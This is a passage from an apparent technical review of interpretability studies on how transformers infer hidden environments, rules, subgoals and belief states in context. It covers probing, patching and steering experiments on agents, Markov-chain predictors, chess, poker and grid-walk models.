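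With its weights frozen, the agent tended to start as if R2 applied. In one R1 episode, it put a triangle in bucket 2, which the game rejected, and then tried bucket 3. It next put an object in bucket 1, and the game accepted the move, so by the table the object must have been a star. The agent had not yet tried a star in that episode, so it must have carried over what it had learned from the triangle. Tan and colleagues show this strategy in example episodes and call the evidence qualitative. A perfect agent that started with a guess would average half a rejected move per board.

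The agent could do all this without representing which rule applies. Because it starts with the same guess, it only needs to detect whether the history contains a rejection. The eight-round window makes it possible to test whether the agent does this or infers the rule. If the first move fails and the next nine succeed, the failure has dropped out of the input by the tenth attempt, leaving eight accepted moves that all fit R1. An agent that looks only for rejections would return to R2 and get the last object wrong, while one that infers the rule from accepted moves would get it right.

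### Do the features track the rule or the move?

Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the tokens where the network chooses its coordinates and bucket. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features. They also trained the features to predict the agent's action scores, which makes the features more useful for explaining behaviour but also biases them towards encoding the next action.

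They compared the features with eight labels, one for each shape and each bucket that the agent might choose. There was no label for the rule. For each label, they collected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active, then measured how well each group as a whole covered 10,000 held-out activations:

| Labels | Decisions with the label that the group covers | Group's precision |
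|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

The group of features for a bucket covers every decision that uses that bucket, but its precision is only 51.3%, so it is active on roughly twice as many decisions as use the bucket. Each feature is precise, but different features make different mistakes, and the group's errors include all of them.

Two individual features relate more closely to the hidden rule. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret it as testing a hypothesis. It seems to distinguish an opening guess from a later, informed move. If it were active whenever a circle went to bucket 1, it would also be active on many moves made after R2 was confirmed, and the success rate would be above half. It can't represent an inferred rule, since the agent has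 no evidence at the start of an episode.

The other, dimension 8720, is active when the agent correctly puts squares in bucket 2, as R1 requires. It could encode R1 or only the move "square to bucket 2". An agent that starts by assuming R2 makes that move only after a rejection has ruled R2 out, so the move is nearly always correct, and a feature for the move alone would show the same pattern.

The task itself creates this difficulty because, once the shape is known, the rule and the bucket determine each other, so any change to the inferred rule also changes the correct move. A third rule, R3, would help if it agreed with R1 on circles but not on the other shapes. Replacing R1 with R3 inside the network should then change its choices for the other shapes but not for circles.

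Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, met the same problem in models trained only to predict text. They gave six language models long sequences of letters from artificial sources that move between hidden states. Linear probes recovered the posterior over those states, called the belief state, with peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. But the probabilities of the next letter are a linear function of the belief state, so changing the belief also changes the prediction. In one family of sources, Mess3, the belief state is also a linear function of those probabilities, so no linear probe can tell the belief from the prediction.

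In two other families, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities did. Balcells and colleagues also changed the belief in a direction that did not affect the next prediction, and probes could still detect the change in later layers. It remains unresolved whether the change affects predictions beyond the current letter. The same question would apply to a feature for a hidden rule, since an agent needs the rule for later moves as well as the next one.

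Even two rules permit a partial test. Suppose a network stores the shape and the bucket separately, and a linear probe predicts the rule by adding a score for each. To get circles right under both rules, the probe must score bucket 0 higher for R1 than bucket 1. Stars require bucket 1 above 3, triangles 3 above 2, and squares 2 above 0. These requirements can't all hold, because together they would place bucket 0 above itself, so the probe can get at most seven of the eight correct moves right. To recover the rule perfectly, it would need more than separate shape and bucket features, although joint features such as "square to bucket 2" would be enough.

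Tan and colleagues analysed saved activations but did not test how changing a feature affected the next move, which would be more decisive. If a patch changed the network's rule from R1 to R2, it should redirect circles from bucket 0 to 1, stars from 1 to 3, squares from 2 to 0 and triangles from 3 to 2. A patch that only encoded a bucket would push all four shapes towards the same bucket. The researcher would also have to stop the network from recomputing the rule from the earlier rounds, as in the bandit tasks.

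### Experts with unstated subgoals

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports interventions in networks that infer a demonstrator's goal. In the main gridworld, an expert crosses a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, visiting certain colours in order. The layout is random and fully visible, but the expert's destination is hidden. A six-layer transformer learns to predict the expert's next action from data that contain observations and actions but no rewards or goal labels.

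Each subgoal is a pair of colours: 0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, or 6 then 7. Every training task is a sequence of three subgoals. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle of the network onward, compared with 25% for guessing. Within an episode, the probability that the probe assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the expert moved. Kobayashi and colleagues describe this as a belief about the expert's goal.

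Part of this rise could come from remembering the colours the expert has visited and knowing the training tasks, without inferring its intentions from its movements. Once the expert has visited colour 0, its subgoal must be "0 then 1", so the last colour is enough to identify the subgoal. The list of 16 training tasks also leaves exactly two possibilities for the next subgoal after each completed one. An observer that knew only this list and the colours visited so far would be right 25% of the time on the way to the first colour, 50% on the way to the third and fifth, and always on the way to the second, fourth and sixth. If all six stretches were equally long, its average would be 71%.

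By that rough standard, 50% is a modest score. The network may contain information that a linear probe can't read, or it may not track the subgoal very well. Testing the probe only on the way to the first colour of each pair would be more informative, because the expert's movements there distinguish the remaining possibilities.

The subgoal is at least easier to separate from the next action than the rule was in the Game of Hidden Rules. The colours change places in every episode, so "go to colour 0" can require a step in any direction. A probe that could decode only the next step would therefore predict the colour poorly, unless it could also combine that step with the layout.

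### Steering towards a subgoal

To control the transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small matrix U for each subgoal while keeping the transformer's own weights fixed. At one layer, the matrix changes the activation vector e to

e + Ue.

The researchers then switched the four matrices on in the right order for a new task with six subgoals. The task was twice as long as any in training, and its subgoals came in an order that never appeared in training. The success rate was high when the matrices were near the middle of the network. Random sampling from the uncontrolled model would complete such a task about once in a million attempts.

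This is strong evidence of control across many query states, since each matrix has to work wherever the agent and the colours are. It is weaker evidence that the belief found by the probe drives the action. Kobayashi and colleagues trained the matrices to produce the right actions, and did not take them from the probe or from another run. Because U multiplies the current activation, the adjustment can also depend on the layout. The later layers may be carrying out a subgoal, as the researchers think, but the matrix could be carrying out part of it.

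Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find such adjustments without subgoal labels. With access to the whole sequence during training, including future steps, it learned to switch adjustments almost exactly when the subgoal changed. When they trained both networks together instead, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again. Learning to predict actions first therefore seems to give the transformer an internal structure that fits the subgoals. Some training on predicting the next observation also helped, as it did for the recurrent bandit agents. However, they suspect that the worst failures without it were specific to their environment.

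The metacontroller's adjustments gave only partial control when the researchers reused them in new situations. The researchers tested them on a simulated four-legged robot, using a state-space model (a recurrent alternative to a transformer) as the base network. Inserting an adjustment for one colour in the middle of a run raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred one after the other during training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. These adjustments were noisy samples collected in other layouts, so the figures probably understate how much control is possible.

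### Where the belief is readable and where control works

Linear probes could read the subgoal in layers from the middle of the gridworld transformer almost to its output, though accuracy fell again at the last layer in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps. Changing the subgoal worked best near the middle and had less effect in later layers, even where probes could still read it. Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation is that the network takes several layers to turn a long-term subgoal into a single step, so a late change leaves too little computation to work out a new step.

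Studies of language models find a similar gap between the best layer for probing a quantity and the best layer for steering it, but which comes first varies. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the best layer for probing was 29% to 100% of the way through three multimodal models, while the best layer for steering was 48% to 74% of the way through. The paper proposes that steering at a layer requires the quantity to be readable there and enough layers to follow. This rule is incomplete, since its prediction of the best steering layer was off by nine layers in one model. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that a conversation partner's inferred expertise was most readable at layer 8, but changing it had no effect until near layer 36.

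The best layer for probing can differ from the best layer for steering, but it doesn't always. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD. In MDLM, probes did best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, steering worked best at layers 8 to 10, where probing also did well. The paper suggests that the training loss explains the difference between the models. For a DPT, a researcher should therefore try patches at every layer, since the estimate may not yet affect the action, or may no longer affect it, at the layer with the best probe.

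### How far had the learner got?

In algorithm distillation, the demonstrator is also a learner whose policy changes over time. Laskin and colleagues point out that the transformer therefore has to infer the learner's current policy from the history. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes two steps, in which the model implicitly identifies the task and then acts as the source algorithm would on it. The second step must account for the learner's progress, because the same algorithm acts differently early and late in its training.

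In Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues filled the transformer's context with episodes from policies at various stages of the source learner's training, from almost random to almost expert. The transformer improved on each of these policies, and did so faster when the policy in the context was better. The control network trained only on expert play mostly stayed at the level of the policy in its context.

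These results fit a network that infers the learner's progress, but they could also fit one that infers only the environment, because a skilled learner visits the goal more often and its history therefore reveals more about the environment. A researcher could test between these explanations by comparing histories that contain the same evidence about the goal but different signs of competence. For example, after finding the goal once, one learner could return directly and another could first wander over squares it had already ruled out. The two histories would lead to different estimates of progress but the same estimate of the environment.

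Comparing source algorithms is another way to separate environment inference from action inference. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) argues that distilled agents inherit the source algorithm's inefficiencies, but that a model of how the environment responds need not. A representation of the environment should therefore stay the same when the same evidence comes from an efficient learner instead of an inefficient one.

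Chess provides the clearest example of a network that represents both the world and the demonstrator. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers only to predict the next character in written records of human games. Linear probes on the 16-layer model identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. Probes also distinguished strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network.

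When Karvonen erased a piece from the model's internal board, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the edited board, up from 40.5% without the intervention. Adding a "high skill" vector instead made the model play better. In games that began with 20 random moves, the vector raised its win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%, compared with an increase from 69.6% to 72.3% in ordinary games. A likely explanation is that the random moves resembled beginners' play, so the model predicted more beginners' moves.

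A network can represent its environment accurately and still make a bad move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves and receives the players' ratings as input, so it doesn't have to infer them. The paper uses positions in which the model blunders at low ratings and plays the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 facts about the position, such as threats to a piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating, but the model chose the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest rating band and 89.4% of the time in the highest band reported.

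Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, and accuracy in the lowest band rose to 82.8%. The activations already contained the information needed for the better move at low ratings. Similarly, an agent trained by algorithm distillation could correctly estimate the goal's location but still make the hesitant moves of a learner that has not found it.

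## Recognising a known environment or estimating a new one: transformers trained on Markov chains

The agent in the Game of Hidden Rules had only two rules to tell apart, so it could store both in its weights and use the history to work out which one applied. This approach becomes impractical when training covers thousands of environments or when the network has to handle new ones. The network then has to estimate what it needs from the history, and it may not need to model the whole environment.

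The most detailed comparison of these two methods comes from transformers that only predict Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on fixed collections of chains and varied the number of chains in the collection. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) then traced the circuits that such networks use.

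In the later study, each chain has ten states and a table of transition probabilities between them. The researchers drew K tables at random before training and generated each training sequence, up to 256 states long, from one of them. The network is a two-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers, and it predicts the next state at every position. The chain corresponds to the hidden environment and the current state to the query state, but there are no actions or rewards.

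### Four ways to predict the next state

The trained networks nearly always behave like one of four ideal predictors. Two memorise, considering only the K training chains, and two generalise, considering every chain that the random draw could have produced. In each pair, one uses only how often each state occurs, and the other uses how often one state follows another. Park and colleagues could reproduce a network's predictions almost exactly with a weighted mix of the four, so a network can also be partway between them.

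The better memorising predictor, which uses transitions, is

P(next) = Σₖ P(chain k | history) × Tₖ(next | current),

where Tₖ is the table of chain k. This is the formula for an ideal DPT, with the probability of a next state in place of the probability that an action is best. The better generalising predictor replaces the sum over K chains with an integral over all possible tables, and the integral has a simple answer:

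(m + 1) / (n + 10).

Here n is the number of earlier visits to the current state, and m is how many of those visits were followed immediately by the candidate state.

Both predictors are exactly Bayesian and differ only in their priors. The second predictor never needs to estimate the whole chain. Each state's transition probabilities come from a separate random draw, so what follows state 3 is no evidence about what follows state 7. When there are only K possible chains, seeing what follows state 3 helps to rule some of them out, and so helps to predict what follows state 7.

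### One prediction by both routes

Take a made-up case with two states, X and Y, and two stored chains that are equally likely at the start:

| Stored chain | Probability that Y follows X | Probability that X follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The history is X, Y, X, Y, Y, X, and the network has to predict the next state. A memorising predictor first computes the probability of the five transitions under each chain, which is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.104 for chain 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0013 for chain 2. This ignores the slight evidence from the first state. Chain 1 therefore has a posterior probability of 0.99, and the probability that Y comes next is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.89.

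The generalising predictor counts what followed each earlier X. There were two earlier Xs, and Y followed both. With two states instead of ten, the formula gives Y a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75. The three transitions out of Y do not affect this probability.

Recognition gives more confident predictions because it uses all the transitions and can draw on stored tables. For example, with 128 chains, the ideal memorising predictor comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the generalising one needs about 10,000 to match it.

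Recognition can fail badly on a chain that isn't stored. Suppose Y follows X with probability 0.9, as in chain 1, but X follows Y with probability 0.2, as in chain 2. About two thirds of the transitions will then be from Y to Y, which is evidence for chain 2. Given a long history, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to chain 2 and gives Y a probability of 0.2 after X, while the lookup approaches the correct value of 0.9.

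### The two circuits

To find out how the networks do this, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph of 23 connections between its parts. They replaced the vector carried by each connection, one at a time, with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept the important connections as a circuit, averaged all the others at once, and added or removed connections where that helped.

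The generalising circuit is an induction head, a two-layer arrangement that also occurs in language models. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each position, so every position records one transition. The second layer finds the positions whose recorded previous state matches the current state, and averages the states there. In the example, it would find the two Ys that came after earlier Xs. The rest of the network only has to turn this average into probabilities, so the procedure doesn't require a summary of the whole chain.

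The memorising circuit has three stages, which the paper calls encoder, pool and decoder. The first attention layer again brings in the previous state, and the first MLP encodes each transition as a vector λ. The second attention layer then spreads its attention over the whole sequence and pools these vectors into an average:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

This average is a task vector, a compact representation of which chain produced the sequence. The second MLP combines φ with the current state and decodes the transition probabilities of a stored chain.

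In the two-chain example, λ could be a single number, the logarithm of how much more likely the transition is in chain 1 than in chain 2. Its value is 1.50 for X to Y, 1.39 for Y to X and −1.39 for Y to Y. The average over the five transitions is 0.88. Multiplying by five gives log odds of 4.39, or 81 to 1 in favour of chain 1. The average would be the same for 500 transitions in the same proportions, so a network also needs the length of the history to compute the exact posterior.

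The encoder has to be non-linear, so the circuit needs an MLP before the pooling step. If λ were the sum of a code for the previous state and a code for the next one, averaging would preserve only how often each state occurs. A sequence that alternates between X and Y would then look almost the same as one with a long run of Xs followed by a long run of Ys.

The traced memorising circuit worked on its own in a network trained on 32 chains but performed poorly in networks trained on 64 and 128, where adding single connections helped only a little. The three-stage description therefore leaves out some of what the 64- and 128-chain networks do, even though they passed the more direct test of patching.

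### Moving a chain from one run to another

If φ represents the chain, replacing it should change which chain the network uses to make predictions, but not the current state. Gibson and colleagues tested this by saving the output of the second attention layer while the network read a sequence from one chain, then patching it into a run on a sequence from another. In a network trained on 128 chains, the patched predictions matched those of a predictor that took its posterior from the first sequence and its current state from the second.

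A task vector and an induction head's output should have different effects when patched into another run. Suppose the vector comes from a run with the history X, Y, X, Y, Y, X, and the receiving run is currently at Y. A task vector for chain 1 should make the network predict X with probability 0.79, because chain 1 usually goes from Y to X. An induction head's output would favour Y, because it would contain what followed earlier occurrences of X, the source run's current state.

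This satisfies conditions 4 and 5 from the earlier list, at least for prediction, because the swapped vector changes the output correctly across different current states. Condition 3, mediation, holds largely because of the architecture. The second attention layer is the last, so evidence from the distant past has almost no other way to reach the output. In a deeper network, later layers could attend to the raw history again, so the same result would be more surprising.

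The patch does not show whether φ contains the posterior over the K chains or transition frequencies from which the second MLP infers the chain. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders for both. Because each can be partly inferred from the other, they also built comparison vectors, some optimised to identify the chain and others to record the frequencies.

The network's task vectors identified the chain better than the vectors optimised for frequencies did, as long as K was not too large for the network's width. They were worse at recovering the frequencies than the vectors optimised for identity. The identity decoder outputs a probability for every chain, and its training loss is lowest when those probabilities equal the posterior, so these results favour the view that the task vectors encode the posterior.

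A vector of 64 numbers also cannot hold separate counts of all 100 possible transitions, so training has to select what to keep. The estimated amount of information the vector carried about the chain rose during training towards the amount needed to identify one chain among K. This evidence does not show that the probabilities are well calibrated, and the decoder could miss frequencies stored in a non-linear form. Still, it supports an explicit posterior much better than the bandit studies do.

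### How the number of chains and the length of training decide

Every network first learns to predict from the frequencies of single states and ignores the current one. What it learns next depends on K:

| Training chains | Next method learned | Method after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recognition, at first from state frequencies | Recognition from transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Induction head | Recognition from transitions |
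| More than about 7,000 | Induction head | Induction head |

In the middle range, a network switches methods during training. It predicts new chains well for a while, then slowly memorises the training chains and gets worse at new ones. Someone who examined only one checkpoint would therefore find a clear chain representation if it was the last one, but none if it was an early one. The upper threshold is an extrapolation from how the delay before memorising grows with K. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorise, is nearer 5,000.

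The lower threshold arises because the two circuits compete during training. Whichever predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, and therefore more of the training signal, which holds back the other. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how fast each circuit learned. When they slowed the induction head by cutting the learning rate of its attention to the previous state to a tenth, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the true chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. At K = 94, either circuit could become dominant in networks that differed only in their random seed. The threshold therefore depends on more than the data, and there is no reason to expect the same value in another task.

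The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage, because working out which chain is present is easy compared with storing thousands of transition tables. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number of chains the circuit could handle by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found a similar shift in other tasks. Transformers move from memorising to generalising as tasks become more diverse, both when they predict draws from urns and when they fit linear relationships. The kind of diversity also matters. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves that a shallow transformer learns an induction head when the distances between repeated trigger tokens vary enough, and otherwise learns to copy from a fixed position. Adding more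 environments with the same spacing wouldn't meet this condition.

A task vector can support generalising as well as memorising. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average uniformly, which makes an induction head impossible, networks with vectors of about 100 numbers still learned to generalise. That is roughly one number per transition, enough for φ to hold an estimate of a new chain. A network can therefore still use a summary of the environment, however many environments it was trained on, if it is wide enough and has no easier method.

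### Recognition and learning in world models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, drew a similar line for world models, which are networks that predict the next observation from a history, a current state and an action. Environment recognition works like the memorising predictor for Markov chains, with a stored model of each training environment in place of each chain's table. Environment learning uses no stored models. It estimates the probability of the next observation from the history directly, as the share of past cases with this state and action that led to this result:

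P(next, state, action | history) / P(state, action | history).

They derived upper bounds on the errors of recognition and learning. Both bounds contain a term that shrinks with the square root of the history's length. For recognition, this term grows with the number of training environments. In a new environment, the recognition bound also has a term that does not shrink with a longer history, equal to the mismatch between that environment and the closest training environment. The bound for learning depends on the number of states, actions and observations. These bounds suggest that learning should have the lower error when the training environments are numerous and simple, but the true errors might be ordered differently from their upper bounds.

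The experiments agree fairly well with the prediction. In one, networks predicted camera images in random mazes after training on either 128 or 32,000 mazes, with the same total number of images. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios, for which higher is better:

| Training mazes | Known mazes, after 1 step | Known mazes, after 10,000 steps | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 10,000 steps |
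|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.5 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 | 16.8 | 25.1 | 16.4 | 24.7 |

The network trained on 128 mazes did best on those mazes and lost much of its advantage on new ones. The network trained on 32,000 did almost equally well on trained and new mazes. Shuffling some of the observations in the history hurt this second network more, as expected if it relied more on the history and less on its weights.

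Wang and colleagues ran a more specific test with simulated cart-poles, in which a moving cart balances a pole. They varied gravity, the masses and the pole's length. For each new cart-pole, they calculated the error that would result from treating it as the best-matching training environment. The largest errors of a network trained on four environments were close to this value, as expected if the network treats each new system as one from its training. With more training environments, the errors fell below this value.

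These results are behavioural, and a network that is "learning" in this sense may still have a representation of its environment. At run time the maze network keeps only a fixed-size memory of the past, as a recurrent network does, so any information it gathers about a new maze has to fit in that memory, quite possibly as some kind of map. Whether an environment is known or new is a separate question from whether the network summarises it or only looks up what the current state requires.

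### Task heads in language models

Research on language models also uses the words "recognition" and "learning", but with different meanings. A typical prompt contains several film reviews with labels such as "positive" or "negative", and the model must label one more. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) defines task recognition as working out the set of possible labels, and task learning as working out which texts get which label. Neither requires the model to identify a stored environment.

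Each attention head gets a score based on what it writes to the final position. A recognition head writes mainly within the subspace spanned by the labels' output vectors. A learning head pushes the output towards the correct label and away from the others. In Llama3-8B, across seven classification datasets, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of outputs that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

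Part of this result is close to true by construction, because removing a head that was selected for writing labels is likely to reduce the number of labels the model produces. The experiments with altered prompts provide further evidence. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that there was no mapping left to learn, removing the learning heads hardly mattered. Removing the recognition heads had little effect when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens, which suggests that other heads handled the new labels.

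They also added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples. The outputs of recognition heads raised classification accuracy to the level reached with examples, and those of learning heads helped less. But learning heads worked better when the task was writing a review with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed list of answers.

The two functions are separable, but they don't follow the order described in the two-step account. Recognition heads sit deeper in the network than learning heads, so recognising the task is not an early stage that prepares for the rest. Induction heads also overlap mainly with the recognition heads here, while in the Markov-chain networks they are the alternative to recognition. This conflict comes mostly from different definitions of recognition. Under the definition used here, a head that copies earlier labels counts as performing recognition because it promotes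 all the labels in the prompt.

Researchers disagree about how much induction heads matter in language models. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose combined outputs can serve as task vectors.

### Would a network that acts do the same?

The Markov-chain results suggest that decision-making transformers might work differently depending on how many environments they were trained on. A network trained on a few might develop a separate step for inferring the environment, which probes and patches can find, while one trained on many might lose that step and retrieve only the evidence relevant to the current query. Both could perform well, but researchers who studied one would be wrong to assume the other works the same way. This remains a guess, because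 the networks in these experiments only make predictions and don't choose actions.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a related hypothesis that early agents of this kind find similar training tasks and act as if they were in one of them. This can't fully explain how DPTs behave. In Dark Room, an agent that mistook a test goal for the nearest training goal would walk to the wrong square and earn nothing, but Lee and colleagues' network did well on the test goals.

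Another difference between Dark Room and the Markov chains counts against the second half of the conjecture. The induction head is enough for a random chain because each state's transitions are unrelated to the others'. In Dark Room, looking up earlier visits to the current square would not reveal the direction of a goal across the room, so a summary remains useful however many goals there are in training. The environment step seems most likely to disappear when an environment consists of many unrelated facts.

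A contextual bandit would make a good test. It could have ten contexts and five arms, with a table giving each arm's payout rate in each context. The researcher would draw K tables at random, with K ranging from 8 to well over 10,000, and train two-layer DPTs of several widths for each K. The query context would go at the end of the input, and the researcher would save checkpoints throughout training.

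One measurement uses only the network's behaviour on training tables, with the query context left out of the history. A network that recognises the table can still choose the right arm, but one that looks up earlier pulls in the same context has none to use and should be right about 20% of the time.

For the patch, the researcher saves the second attention layer's output at the query position from a run with table A and context 3, and inserts it into a run with table B and context 7. The network should then choose the best arm in table A for context 7 if the vector stands for the environment, or for context 3 if the network only looks things up. Repeating the patch with tables not seen in training would show whether a network can also hold an estimate of a new environment.

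A second set of tables could then test whether the number of training environments or their structure matters more. In this set, a few hidden numbers determine all fifty payout rates, so a pull in one context gives information about the others. If the number of environments matters more, the environment step should disappear at large K in both sets. If the links between contexts matter more, it should disappear only in the first set.

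## Transformers trained to predict walkers and interacting agents

In the Markov-chain experiments, the hidden chain stayed the same for a whole sequence. Many sources also have a hidden state that changes from one token to the next, so an observer has to track it. Because researchers can calculate the exact posterior at every position, they have studied in unusual detail how small transformers predict such sources, though none of these networks chooses actions.

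### Beliefs about a changing hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer updates its belief state, the posterior over these hidden states, after every token. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a three-state source for which the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activation vectors to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the map, the points collapsed to the centre, so the fitting alone could not have produced the fractal.

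A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. Suppose a source endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and the observer doesn't know where in the cycle it started. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before the observer has seen any tokens and after it has seen a 1 followed by a 0. But if the next bit is 0, the one after it will be 1 with probability ⅔ if the observer had seen no tokens, and with certainty if it had seen the 1 and the 0. An observer that stored only its prediction for the next bit couldn't distinguish these two situations.

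Shai and colleagues tested for such extra information with a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. Distances between the network's vectors matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). However, the linear map worked only on the joined vectors from all layers, and no single layer held the whole belief. Patching one layer would therefore change only part of the belief.

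They did not test whether the network uses these beliefs. Good prediction also does not require a linear representation. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without one.

It isn't obvious how a transformer could compute a belief state at all, because Bayes' rule works through the tokens one at a time and attention handles them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, traced the computation in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After attention, the vectors match a simplified belief. It consists of the average belief π plus a separate correction for each earlier token s, as if that token were the only one seen:

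π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π].

In one network, a token's weight was multiplied by about 0.55 for each further step into the past, which matches the rate at which the source's current state stops depending on its earlier states. The weighted sum of the tokens leaves out interactions between tokens, but the MLP that follows converts it into a very close approximation of the true posterior.

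### Beliefs in language models and a poker transformer

A language model that reads such a sequence has to infer from its context which source produced the tokens and which hidden state that source is in now. Inferring the source is closer to environment inference. Balcells and colleagues draw this distinction, but their probes measure only how the models represent the hidden state. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. The main probes used tokens from position 15,000 onwards, when the models had probably settled on a source, so the high probe scores don't show how the models represent the source.

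Balcells and colleagues also changed the belief at the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the predictions to match the new belief, about as accurately as the unmodified model normally predicts. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. When they steered earlier layers, later layers often erased the change and restored the original prediction. A transformer that recomputes its belief from the raw history could behave this way, and a patch on a bandit agent would face the same problem.

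Poker has a more natural hidden state, the other players' cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated six-player hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a small non-linear probe did so with about 98%. But the rank follows from cards in the model's input, so identifying it requires no inference about anything hidden.

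Kamel and colleagues' other target was equity, a player's chance of winning, with the opponents' cards masked. A non-linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with simulated equity, accounting for about a third of its variance. This is weak evidence of a belief about the opponents, because a pair of aces is strong whatever they hold. A better target would be the posterior over an opponent's cards, which should shift when that opponent raises. Both quantities were most readable in the earliest layers. Kamel and colleagues used only probes, so the model may not use either quantity to predict play.

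### A walk that must end in the right place

Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, studied a world with an explicit map. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. It must finish at a set endpoint, and every 20-step path that does so is equally likely. The transformer never receives coordinates. It reads at most the first eight moves and learns to predict the next one at each point.

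The deadline makes the walker drift towards its endpoint, and the drift grows as time runs out. The probabilities are easiest to write with the diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, because every move changes each of them by exactly 1. If Δu and Δv are those changes, p_u and p_v are the endpoint's coordinates and τ is the number of steps left, then without obstacles

P(move) = ¼ × [1 + Δu (p_u − u)/τ] × [1 + Δv (p_v − v)/τ].

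A walker that must return to the centre might be at (3, 1) after six moves, with 14 moves left. It then goes left with probability 0.37, down with 0.28, up with 0.20 and right with 0.15. If it had only six moves left, the probability of going left from the same place would be 0.56.

The time and the two coordinates are therefore a sufficient statistic. The order of the moves is irrelevant, as the order of the pulls is in a bandit. The same holds in all three variants of the task:

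| Variant | Endpoint | Blocked squares |
|---|---|---|
| L | The centre | None |
| D | (−4, 0) or (4, 0), with equal probability | None |
| O | The centre | (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) |

Variant D is the closest to the tasks of a decision-making transformer, because the endpoint is hidden and stays the same throughout the walk. The walker's position is evidence about the endpoint. For example, a walker at (2, 0) after six moves is nine times as likely to be heading for (4, 0) as for (−4, 0), because nine times as many of its possible remaining paths end at (4, 0).

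Variant O tests whether the network keeps information that the next move doesn't require. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), obstacles block moves left and right, so the next move is up or down with equal probability. Only later moves depend on which of the three squares the walker is in.

### From moves to a position, and from a position to the next move

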